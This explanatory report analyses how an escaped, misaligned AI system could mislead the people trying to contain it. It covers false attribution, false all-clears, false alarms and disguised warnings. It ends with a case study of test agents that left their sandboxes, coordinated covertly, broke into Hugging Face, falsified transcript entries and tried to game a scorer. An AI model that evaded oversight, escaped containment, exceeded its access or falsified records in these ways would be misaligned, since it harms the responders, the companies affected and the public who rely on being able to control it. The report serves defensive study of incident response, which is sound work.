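# How a misaligned AI system could misdirect the response to its own containment

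## What do responders need to know to contain an escaped AI system?

An AI agent is a program that uses a trained AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision. It makes a plan, uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, checks the results and picks its next action. Companies already give agents access to code, cloud accounts and internal networks. An agent with this access can do harm if it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Researchers call a system that does this misaligned.

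The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes two routes to misalignment. A developer may give the system a goal that only approximates the intended one. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Or the system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

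Most misaligned behaviour is a nuisance that somebody can correct. The extreme case is loss of control, which the report defines as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system that is able to undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree about how likely this is, and some think it implausible.

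Other definitions are looser. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) drew on 130 earlier works and sorted outcomes into three bands, from minor deviations through severe events that people could still contain with difficulty to human extinction. The strict definition suits a discussion of response because it excludes every case in which an operator can simply switch off a server.

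The responders who would have to find and remove an escaped AI system would probably include the developer's security staff, cloud and network companies, and government agencies. Decisions could go as high as the US National Security Council. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues simulated the council's principals' committee for the research institute RAND in *Infinite Potential* (2025).

### From the first alarm to recovery

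*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the work into detection, verification, containment, neutralisation and recovery. This sequence comes from ordinary computer security. The current standard guide in that field, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), covers much the same activities but spreads them across an organisation's whole security programme. According to the guide, organisations once finished with most incidents in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. Responders to an escaped AI system should expect to work on several steps at once, with some of their early conclusions still in doubt.

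Detection means noticing that something may be wrong. Most of the evidence is routine, such as login records, network traffic, alerts from security software, an unexplained cloud bill or a complaint from another company. There is too much of it for people to read, so software has to filter it first. Public reports of odd AI behaviour are a newer source. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control, describes a project at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The project analysed more than 183,000 transcripts of chatbot conversations and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming, which is the covert pursuit of misaligned aims. That is about one incident for every 260 transcripts, and none was an escape.

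Verification is harder because it involves several questions. The first is whether the alarm is real, since a faulty sensor or a forgotten security test can look like an intrusion. To find out, responders can compare logs from separate machines, examine the affected computers directly and ask the developer which models were running at the time.

Responders then need to know whether the loss of control is adversarial or accidental. Gruetzemacher calls it adversarial when a system works against human control, and accidental when, for example, many agents interact faster than people can supervise them. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers that responders can reset quickly, like a halt in stock trading. Measures against an adversarial system should escalate and stay in place until responders have confirmed that the threat is gone. Evidence of which kind they face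 would come from the system's outputs, its files and its transcript, the record of an agent's actions and reasoning that investigators read afterwards. Gruetzemacher concedes that the framework does not explain how to tell the two apart during detection.

Responders need to know who or what caused the incident, a question known as attribution. A criminal gang with AI tools, a government, a developer's botched experiment and a system that nobody directs could all leave similar traces. Investigators would look at account registrations, payments, stolen passwords and resemblances to earlier attacks. The answer determines whom they can usefully approach. Police can arrest members of a gang and a government may respond to a diplomatic protest, but neither option is available for a system with no human operator.

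Containment means stopping the system from spreading or acting, whether or not anyone has removed it, so responders need to know where it is running. Lists of hardware, cloud billing records and network traffic all help. Bollinger and colleagues put most weight on traffic to the companies that run large models for customers over the internet. They consider this the most reliable place to look because a highly capable agent needs a great deal of computation for each step of its reasoning, and a small number of cloud providers supply that computation. However, outsiders see much less of a system that runs entirely on private machines, and they rate the feasibility of spotting replication across infrastructure as low unless regulators can obtain the data.

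Finding only some of the machines an escaped AI system is running on can leave responders worse off than they realize. Nelson and colleagues call estimating an incident's magnitude one of the most challenging parts of a response, and warn that a superficial search may let the incident continue on machines nobody is watching. More observation would improve the estimate but also give the intruder time to spread, so responders have to choose between learning more and acting sooner.

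Neutralisation means removing the threat so that responders can safely lift the containment measures. Gruetzemacher treats it as a separate step because responders who reconnect the networks while a working copy survives are back where they started. Searches that find nothing and weeks without suspicious activity can't confirm that the system is gone, because responders would see the same if a copy were dormant. Gruetzemacher expects that a contained system would probably not make itself known and that people would be tempted to restore service. Replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence, but Gruetzemacher doubts anyone would pay for this short of a near-existential disaster.

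During recovery, responders return services to normal and need to know whether they can trust the systems they are restoring. Nelson and colleagues advise them to check backups for signs of compromise before using them, check the restored systems before putting them online, and monitor them afterwards. They also advise using set criteria to decide when recovery is over. Responders might discover only at this stage that they reached a wrong answer during neutralisation.

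### Deception and its lookalikes

Responders rely on evidence at each of these steps, and an escaped system might be able to supply some of it. The terms for this kind of misdirection come mainly from war and espionage.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Deliberately causing a false belief in order to change what someone does | A family leaves a lamp on while away, so that burglars think somebody is home and try another house |
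| Feint | A real but limited action that draws attention or forces away from the main one | An army attacks one bridge with a small force while most of its troops cross the river upstream |
| Decoy | A false object or trace that the target takes for the real thing | From the air, an inflatable tank looks like a real one |
| False flag | Evidence that someone plants so that others blame an act on a third party | A raiding ship flies another country's flag, and the victims blame that country |
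| Channel | Any route by which evidence reaches responders or an intelligence service | A security camera shows a guard who is at the gate |
| Feedback | Information that tells a deceiver whether the target believes the deception | The owners of the inflatable tank overhear an order to bomb it |

Military doctrine defines some of these terms more narrowly. In the US definition reprinted by The Lightning Press, a publisher of military handbooks, a feint must involve contact with the enemy, and a show of force without contact is a demonstration. Investigators can expose a decoy by inspecting it closely, because the object is false, but a feint involves real contact, so inspecting it only confirms that an attack is under way. The target's mistake is about how important that attack is, and no amount of forensic work on that attack alone will correct it.

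The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, the US manual on military deception, uses "conduit" for what the table calls a channel, and includes a diagram of how information travels through one to a decision maker. The idea is useful because responders can list the logs, sensors and people that inform each decision, then ask which of them an escaped system could influence. Defenders can also use deception. Nelson and colleagues tell investigators to check any deception technology the defenders have installed, such as decoy computers that record what an intruder does.

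Much misleading evidence does not come from deception. Suppose a cloud company tells responders that the escaped system is not running in one of its data centres, when it is. A technician may have searched the wrong list of machines, which is an error. The company may have deleted the relevant logs after thirty days, which is missing data. The system may have avoided leaving records, which is concealment. Or it may have faked records of ordinary customer work, and only this last case is plainly deception.

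Errors, missing logs, concealment and deception call for different reactions. A second technician can catch an error. Missing logs should leave responders about as unsure as before, although people under pressure easily read "no record" as "no activity". Concealment also leaves a gap, and responders who notice it know that they lack an answer. Deception gives them a false answer, which may lead them to send their people to the wrong place.

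Concealment and deception can overlap. If a system deletes a few lines from a log that responders believe to be complete, the deletion misleads them as a false statement would. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, counts the omission of key information by any AI system as deception. Keeping concealment separate seems more useful during an incident, because responders look for hidden evidence and planted evidence in different ways.

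It is also fair to ask what "deliberately" can mean for a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* avoids the question by defining deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, without assuming anything about whether the system has experiences. For practical purposes, responders can treat a false signal as deliberate if the system produced it because of the belief it would create. One clue would be that the signal changes depending on who is watching. Responders may not be able to settle whether a signal was deliberate during an incident, but they can still decide how far to rely on it as evidence.

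### What the published frameworks leave out

Work on responding to loss of control is recent, and most of it concerns preparation or containment. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found that detection depended on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. Apollo Research calls for emergency response plans but concentrates on limiting what AI systems can access and do. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators, including deception, and a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. Their scheme would help people judge how close a loss of control might be, but it would be much less help to someone deciding which data centre to disconnect.

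Gruetzemacher covers the response itself in the most detail, but explicitly sets detection and verification outside the framework's scope. He defends that choice by arguing that a good response should still work when detection and verification are poor, and that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect and verify than small ones.

Both defences have some merit. An automatic circuit-breaker can work without anyone knowing who caused a problem, and a disaster on a national scale would be hard to miss. But responders could know that a disaster is happening without knowing where the system is running or whether it has gone. The framework also depends heavily on the step it leaves out. It keeps measures against an adversarial system in place until verification confirms success, and it calls for extremely high confidence before the most drastic measures, though a footnote acknowledges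 that such confidence may not come quickly. False signals would undermine both the verification and the confidence.

Detection has had more attention since then. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners, listed 12 kinds of observable trace, and rated the feasibility and value of each. They give a low value to activity at an inhuman pace, such as software changes that continue for days without a break, because it is easy to mimic. Their work begins to address the problem of false evidence, though they say that no mature field of loss-of-control detection exists. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, still lists incident response playbooks for AI, including guidance on detection and attribution, as work for organisations to do.

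Real cases cannot yet fill the gap. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that their methods were untested against real incidents because nobody had confirmed one. In July 2026, an AI agent under test attacked a real software project, but that incident was far smaller than anything these frameworks plan for. War has left what is probably the largest record of organised attempts to mislead people searching for an adversary. For some of those attempts, papers and testimony survive from both sides, so historians can compare what the deceivers planned with what their targets believed and did.

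## Which decisions could false signals change?

A false signal matters to responders only if it changes what they do. A forged log entry does no harm if nobody reads it, or if responders believe it but don't change their plans. It therefore makes sense to sort the threats by the false belief each would create and the decision that depends on it.

| False belief | Decision that depends on it | Possible mistake |
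|---|---|---|
| The wrong culprit | Whom to confront and whom to ask for help | A government retaliates against a state that had nothing to do with the attack |
| The wrong place or extent | What to disconnect and where to send people | A team isolates one data centre while copies run in several others |
| A false all-clear | When to lift containment | Networks come back while a working copy survives |
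| A false alarm | Whether to shut down systems that society needs | Officials cut off a region's internet to stop a system that is not there |
| A true warning that looks false | Whether to act at all | A manager closes a genuine alert as a forgotten security test |

All five are hypothetical for an escaped AI system, and they differ a good deal in how much access, knowledge and feedback the system would need.

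### The wrong culprit

The clearest evidence that attribution matters comes from RAND's simulation of the National Security Council's principals' committee. Smith and colleagues ran their Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had two turns, with a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor. Across the four groups, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former US government officials, including seven principals, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The number of officials ranged from one in the third group to everyone in the fourth.

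In the first turn, players learned of a huge cyberattack on American vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks were arriving from around the world. Nobody told the players who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread through computer systems worldwide, and begun taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their motives.

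Every group discussed who was behind the attack, because much else depended on the answer. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, players thought the United States would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks. They regarded these responses as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close collaboration.

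The exercise supports the claim that people with relevant experience thought the right response depended heavily on who was to blame, though they found some actions worth taking regardless, such as hardening the defences of critical infrastructure. It doesn't show that an AI system could cause confusion about who was to blame, because the researchers created that confusion themselves by withholding the culprit's identity. They also made small changes to the scenario between runs.

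False signals about who carried out an attack could start a war. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on autonomous systems and nuclear stability, describes "catalytic" escalation, in which a third party provokes a crisis between two nuclear-armed adversaries because it expects to benefit. In one example, the third party hacks an autonomous weapon during a limited war and turns it on targets that its owner had so far spared. An escaped AI system could have a similar reason to set the United States and China against each other, because they would then be less likely to cooperate against it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that a nuclear attacker cannot expect to go unidentified today, because of launch-detection satellites and nuclear forensics. It suggests that AI could change this, for instance through disinformation that hides the attacker's identity.

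Officials could also mistake a government's cyberattack for the work of a runaway AI. The government responsible would have good reason to blame an AI, and officials who believed this claim might share their defensive plans with the attacker.

To shift blame, a system would need to influence the evidence that investigators use to identify an attacker, and it would help to know whom they already suspected. It might learn from the news whether an accusation was widely believed. However, a government choosing between war and cooperation would also draw on intercepted communications, human sources and direct contact with the accused state, and an escaped system would struggle to influence all of these. Bollinger and colleagues note that an escaped agent has a lineage. A laboratory built it, and decisions about training and deployment made its autonomy possible. Investigators can trace this lineage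 at first, but doing so becomes harder as the agent acquires its own infrastructure.

Developers can also blame the wrong cause in much smaller incidents, even when no AI is deceiving them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a study in which poisoned data in a shared memory was mistaken for misalignment in the model itself. A developer who made that mistake might withdraw or retrain the model and leave the bad data in place. According to the survey, such errors arise when the incident record contains only the agent's final answer or action, without the stored information that shaped it.

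### The wrong place or extent

Responders also have to decide how much to disconnect. Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by the severity of the incident. Class 0 measures are local and disrupt at most a single data centre. Class 1 measures seriously restrict critical infrastructure, such as by shutting down whole cloud regions, cutting networks or disabling robots. Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown that may include electrical power, and it could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher's rule of thumb is to use a class of measures only when the incident is doing roughly as much damage as the measures would.

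A mistake about the system's extent can therefore put responders in the wrong class. If they think it occupies one data centre when it occupies forty, they will stay in Class 0 and fail. Gruetzemacher doubts there will be many cases in between. An incident that has outgrown one facility probably involves many agents or copies, so responders are unlikely to be able to deal with it by closing two or three data centres instead of one.

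Mistakes about where the system is running do the most harm early on. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a highly capable system has become independent but has not yet spread or built up spare infrastructure. Responders who spend this period searching the wrong site may lose their easiest chance to stop it. In a hypothetical case from Bollinger and colleagues, researchers notice unusual use of computing resources and try to isolate the system, but several copies are already running elsewhere. Concealment alone is enough to produce that outcome, and a false trail would make it worse by also using up the investigators' time.

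To mislead responders about its location, a system would have to influence the records they search and know which of those records they trust. Every disconnection would show the system where they were looking. The main obstacle is that a large AI system uses chips and electricity, and several companies keep records of both. Altering a cloud provider's logs would not change the power company's meter readings.

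The best evidence on how well AI agents could hide comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and had access to each company's most capable internal models. It concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one highly robust. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company.

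That is somewhat reassuring, but the assessment period ended on 16 March 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. The companies would also have been searching their own machines, whereas responders to an escape would often be searching machines that belong to somebody else, possibly in another country.

### A false all-clear

If responders lift containment before neutralisation is complete, society will have endured the disruption for little benefit. A second attempt might well be harder. Gruetzemacher notes that the system could have learned from its failure, and officials who had already shut down a region's networks might struggle to get permission to do it again.

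Waiting also does harm, because the containment measures cause more damage the longer neutralisation takes. Gruetzemacher thinks that even a few days without digital infrastructure could cause tremendous shocks to supply chains. Responders would therefore be under heavy pressure to believe that the job was finished, and a surviving system would benefit from that belief.

A team that had deleted one copy might easily assume it was the last. A surviving copy could encourage that belief with very little access, because it would only have to stay dormant. If officials had announced that the emergency would end after thirty quiet days, a copy that learned of this criterion would know how long to wait, and could infer from the return of normal service that the wait had worked.

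On the other hand, containment limits what the system can do. A copy without a network connection cannot influence evidence on other machines or coordinate with other copies. Responders can also restore services in stages, so a mistake does less harm. Gruetzemacher suggests bringing systems back in a restricted "safe mode" while checks continue. He also thinks containment might hold if power returned but networks, including consumer devices, stayed disconnected, although it is unclear how long a society would tolerate that.

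### A false alarm

A false alarm does harm by leading responders to take drastic measures against a threat that is absent or much smaller than it looks. Suppose, for example, that a shutdown would cost $10 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage if the threat were real. Judged by expected cost alone, the shutdown is worth doing when the probability of a real threat is above 10%. A false signal that raised officials' estimate from 5% to 15% would therefore lead them to order the shutdown, but one that raised it from 40% to 90% would not change their decision, because they would have ordered it anyway.

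More destructive measures need more certainty. If the shutdown cost $90 billion, officials would have to be more than 90% sure, and if it also had only a 50% chance of working, it would not be worth doing. This is roughly why Gruetzemacher requires extremely high confidence and the highest political authorisation for Class 2, and thinks automatic circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable there. A circuit-breaker that mistakenly cut off a country's electricity could kill people, while a false trip in one data centre would be an inconvenience.

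The most extreme options look unpromising even when the threat is real. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three that could in theory have global reach and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. He concluded that none was likely to be reliable.

The first is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse might take about 150 detonations. The effect on computers is very uncertain, partly because buildings weaken the pulse. A building with metal siding and no windows would reduce it tenfold. The damage to electrical power and other infrastructure could be massive. The detonations would also look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike to other countries,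 which might launch nuclear strikes in response. Vermeer's condition for using this option is that it must not do more harm than the AI would.

Shutting down the global internet would disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and industrial systems. The shutdown would probably be incomplete because the network has so many redundant routes. At best it would contain the AI system, and people would then have to organise its eradication without the internet. The third option is to release specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue system for computing power or hunt it down. These would do less damage to infrastructure, but a tool capable of beating a rogue AI might need similar independence, so releasing one in response to a false alarm could cause an actual loss of control.

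Vermeer assumes throughout that the authorities have already established that the threat is likely, imminent and catastrophic. A false alarm would lead them to that conclusion wrongly. The RAND players' comments suggest that uncertainty about further attacks might help persuade the authorities. Players said such uncertainty would sway them towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. In the second turn, the players' ideas for striking back ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

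It is less clear why an AI system would provoke any of this, since it needs electricity and computers too, but it might if it expected to recover faster than people could. Vermeer warns that crippling humanity's own infrastructure would be extremely counterproductive if the AI could keep operating, for example by using shielded robots or restoring itself from backups. A smaller false alarm seems more likely, such as one that led defenders to switch off a monitoring tool or a rival AI system.

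Provoking a Class 2 shutdown would also be difficult. The system would have to produce signs of catastrophe in several places that senior officials check separately, and it would need a good idea of what would convince them. Even if they were convinced, the officials might be unable to carry out the shutdown. Players in all four RAND exercises questioned whether the United States could shut down robots, vehicles and other computer-controlled machinery on a wide scale.

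### A true warning that looks false

Security staff dismiss alerts every day, usually correctly. A misaligned system could delay the response by making a genuine alert look routine. Even a short delay could make containment much harder if it came while the system was able to copy itself to outside computers.

AI agents cause accidents, so innocent explanations are easy to find. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident in which an Amazon Web Services coding agent, given a routine bug to fix, decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the production environment and rebuild it. This caused a 13-hour outage. They say the system was working as designed. The next time an agent destroys something important, operators will remember cases like this one and may assume too quickly that it was another accident.

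The weight people give a warning also depends on the reputation of whoever gives it. Bollinger and colleagues list departures and public statements by worried researchers among the possible signs that an AI system is escaping. Officials would give such a statement little weight if they came to believe that the researcher had a grudge or had made the story up. A series of false alarms would similarly reduce the trust of the staff who read alerts, and they might give the twentieth alert much less attention than the first.

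This kind of deception needs less access than raising a false alarm does. The system would only have to influence the information staff use to judge whether an alert is serious, which may include the agent's own account of what it was doing. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that investigators should treat an AI system's transcripts, reasoning and other outputs as untrusted input when the system may be an adversary. The software that records and displays this material is therefore critical to security, because anyone who controls it can decide what investigators see.

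But innocent explanations are often easy to check. If the records attribute an alert to a security test, a phone call to the team that supposedly ran it may settle whether the test took place. The deception is also likely to fail if a second warning arrives by another route, such as a complaint from a company whose servers the system has entered. The danger is greatest when nobody thinks a check is worth making. Bollinger and colleagues found that people review an agent's work less critically as it proves useful, and someone who has stopped reading the agent's output is unlikely to call the team to confirm the test.

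### Would an escaped system do better to stay quiet?

A system trying to survive would probably avoid most of these deceptions, because each false signal leaves evidence that investigators could find. Some account or machine had to produce the signal at a particular time, and the signal may contradict records that the system could not reach. Suppose investigators discover that someone forged the evidence of Chinese involvement in an attack. They still would not know who the attacker is, but they would know that there is one, that it had access to a particular log, and that it wanted them to suspect China. They would have learned none of this if the system had done nothing.

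The record so far supports the sceptics. Rein reports that recent incidents involving misaligned AI systems left significant evidence in reasoning traces, logs and other data, and that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. A system that is bad at hiding evidence would take a large risk by creating false signals, because they would leave more evidence to hide. A more capable system would not necessarily create more false signals either. Bollinger and colleagues suggest that a more capable agent may learn to minimise its traces and pace its activity to avoid detection.

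However, staying quiet only works for a system that can wait. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers an AI system of roughly human ability whose developers may discard it after testing. Such a system has limited time, so it may have reason to act even when its chances are poor. The post is about attempts to destroy humanity, but the reasoning also applies to false signals, since a system that is about to be deleted loses little by leaving a trace. Gruetzemacher similarly thinks that systems that know they will soon be replaced may take significant risks.

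Staying silent also limits what the system can do, because it cannot pursue much of an aim without using computing power and sending network traffic, which responders could detect. Once responders have found some of its machines and started disconnecting others, silence no longer hides the system's existence.

The argument for silence applies most strongly to the wrong culprit and the false alarm, because both require the system to produce a lot of evidence that experts will examine closely. It applies much less to a true warning that looks false, which may take only one plausible excuse, and hardly at all to the false all-clear, since a system that stays quiet to survive will create that belief without forging anything. So responders should mostly expect concealment before anyone has noticed an escape. They have more reason to suspect planted evidence once containment has begun, when the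 system knows they are looking for it and has less to lose.

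## Have AI systems already produced misleading evidence?

AI agents have already falsified records of their own actions, though the known cases are small and the agents were mostly trying to fool software. The fullest evidence comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI could switch the agents off once it knew what they were doing, so this was not a loss of control in the strict sense. But the two companies did not discover until July 20 that they were probably investigating the same intrusion.

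The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent had to break into a target program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had got in. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the open internet and apart from one another.

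### Why did attribution take so long?

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | What the responders concluded |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
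| July 5 | A second alert followed the failure of an internal software server | Staff found that someone had gained administrator access, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests | Staff had blocked the weaknesses they knew about |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected an intruder and shut it out, while OpenAI knew nothing of the attack |
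| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | It blamed an autonomous AI system but did not know which model was responsible |
| July 19 | A new alert reported unusual activity in OpenAI's network | OpenAI saw unexpected behaviour by its models but no link to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | The two companies compared stolen credentials | They were probably looking at the same incident |
| July 21 | OpenAI made a public statement | OpenAI's own models had carried out the attack |

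These events could have happened without any deception. Around May 26, an internal OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The staff who answered the June 27 alert worked out that agents were using the software server as an improvised message board. But when the server failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or see why it mattered. They treated the problem as a compromised server, repaired it and let the tests resume. By the next day, agents had found another way to exchange messages. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

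Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done but not who it was. From thousands of actions spread over many short-lived sandboxes, it correctly inferred that AI agents were running the attack, and it noticed that their software resembled a security research tool. It suggested that the agents ran on either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run). Both suggestions were wrong, since about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, with its cyber safeguards off for the test.

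The companies were in contact before they knew their incidents were connected. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. The alert on July 19 concerned different activity, inside OpenAI's own network. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had used, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

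Attribution came nine days after the break-in began, but only about a day after OpenAI started investigating. Each company held half of the evidence. An agent that wanted to hide its origin would have had to alter records at both companies and at the storage company.

This attribution also relied on OpenAI recognising its own agents and admitting it. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The officials in RAND's exercise would probably have agreed. From July 16 to July 20, nothing in Hugging Face's statement would have ruled out a Chinese origin. A developer that feared retaliation might have kept quiet for much longer.

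### Was any of the activity a decoy?

Hugging Face ran AI analysis software over more than 17,000 logged events and wrote in its disclosure that this helped it "separate genuine impact from decoy activity". It did not identify a decoy or explain what one was supposed to distract it from. If the agents did produce false traces to distract the defenders, this would be a clear case of an AI system misdirecting the response to its own attack.

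Hugging Face published a detailed timeline of the intrusion on July 27. The summary, which Schneier quotes, covers about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 clusters, from the early hours of July 9 to the afternoon of July 13. It describes how the agents reached an outside machine, used it to enter Hugging Face, gained wider access and copied data, including five customer datasets. It does not mention decoys. A day-by-day outline in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists "cleanup" among the 1,130 actions of the last day. This could mean the agents concealed their activity by removing traces of it, or only that they deleted files they no longer needed.

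A more mundane explanation is that hundreds of agents were attempting the same things at once. Many of their actions failed or repeated what another agent had done, and an analyst who expected one coordinated intruder could easily mistake the useless activity for a deliberate distraction. The word "decoy" may also have come from the analysis software. Without an example, the phrase is weak evidence that AI agents have used decoys.

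The timeline is also less reliable because Hugging Face reconstructed much of it from the agents' logs on the outside machine. The agents had full control of that machine and might have been able to change the logs. The company sensibly compared them with records from its own platform. But command logs are a poor guide to the agents' intent. Their recorded reasoning is better evidence of it, and OpenAI held those records.

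### What did the agents falsify, and for whom?

OpenAI let three outside researchers read that reasoning. Their report for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used the new message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

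ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30–40% of its tasks, an agent cannot break into the target through the flaw it has to use. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to obtain flags without breaking in. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying to fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check.

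As part of this effort, some agents falsified entries in their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All the false entries they found were small tests and easy to spot, and no agent had falsified a long stretch of its transcript for a larger aim. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%. Some also tried to remove earlier entries, but the investigators found no case where they succeeded.

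Whenever agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to trick the scorer. They did little to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. One agent wrote in its notes, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" The agents' reasoning was logged, which is how the investigators know what the false entries were for.

A responder who reads the transcript weeks later may also believe a false entry that was meant to fool the scorer. But fooling a team of investigators would have been much harder, because the agents would have had to keep the transcript consistent with the message board, network logs and the transcripts of hundreds of other agents, as well as change the lines they expected the scorer to check.

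The investigators ran several searches for attempts to deceive people and found few. The strongest examples concerned Hugging Face. One agent proposed a malicious change to the company's code and labelled it a temporary diagnostic test. Another chose a stolen account that looked well established, because it thought a data request from that account was more likely to succeed. Agents reasoned much more often about automated security checks, but usually only about the check that blocked their next step. Wijk and colleagues describe nothing that resembles a decoy.

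On at least one occasion, agents held back from deceiving a person. An agent with access to somebody else's email considered writing to a researcher to ask for a private dataset, and asked the message board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent dropped it. The objection was odd, given that agents on the same board were breaking into other people's computers. The investigators found that between three and six agents considered warning a human about what was going on, but none did.

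The transcripts also changed the account of why the attack happened. Hugging Face had inferred from the commands and the data taken that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. The investigators used AI software to classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled about 60% as mainly wanting to learn how the scorer worked, and roughly 30% as mainly wanting solutions or records of other attempts. The investigators did not check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap. Agents with either motive would have looked for the same private datasets, so Hugging Face would have had trouble telling the motives apart.

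### How reliable is the investigation?

OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which covered June 26 to July 13, though almost every transcript dated from July 7 or later. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company responded. OpenAI also chose what data to share and could remove confidential details before publication. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credit to analyse the data.

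The investigators had only six days on site, over three visits, though they had planned a single two-day visit. They began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, but these covered only around 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. Their first search for deception missed that agents had successfully falsified records. They learned this only on the third visit, when OpenAI supplied a larger set of transcripts. A two-day investigation would have understated the deception in OpenAI's transcripts.

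Many of the transcripts were millions of words long, so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised the change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another agent review that episode, it replied that the earlier agent may have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

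The AI agents that read the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying, but are not confident that they would have. Rein advises treating an AI system's transcripts as untrusted input, but here the investigators could not fully trust the software that read the transcripts either. They had no practical alternative, because people could not have read that much material in the six days available, or probably even in six months.

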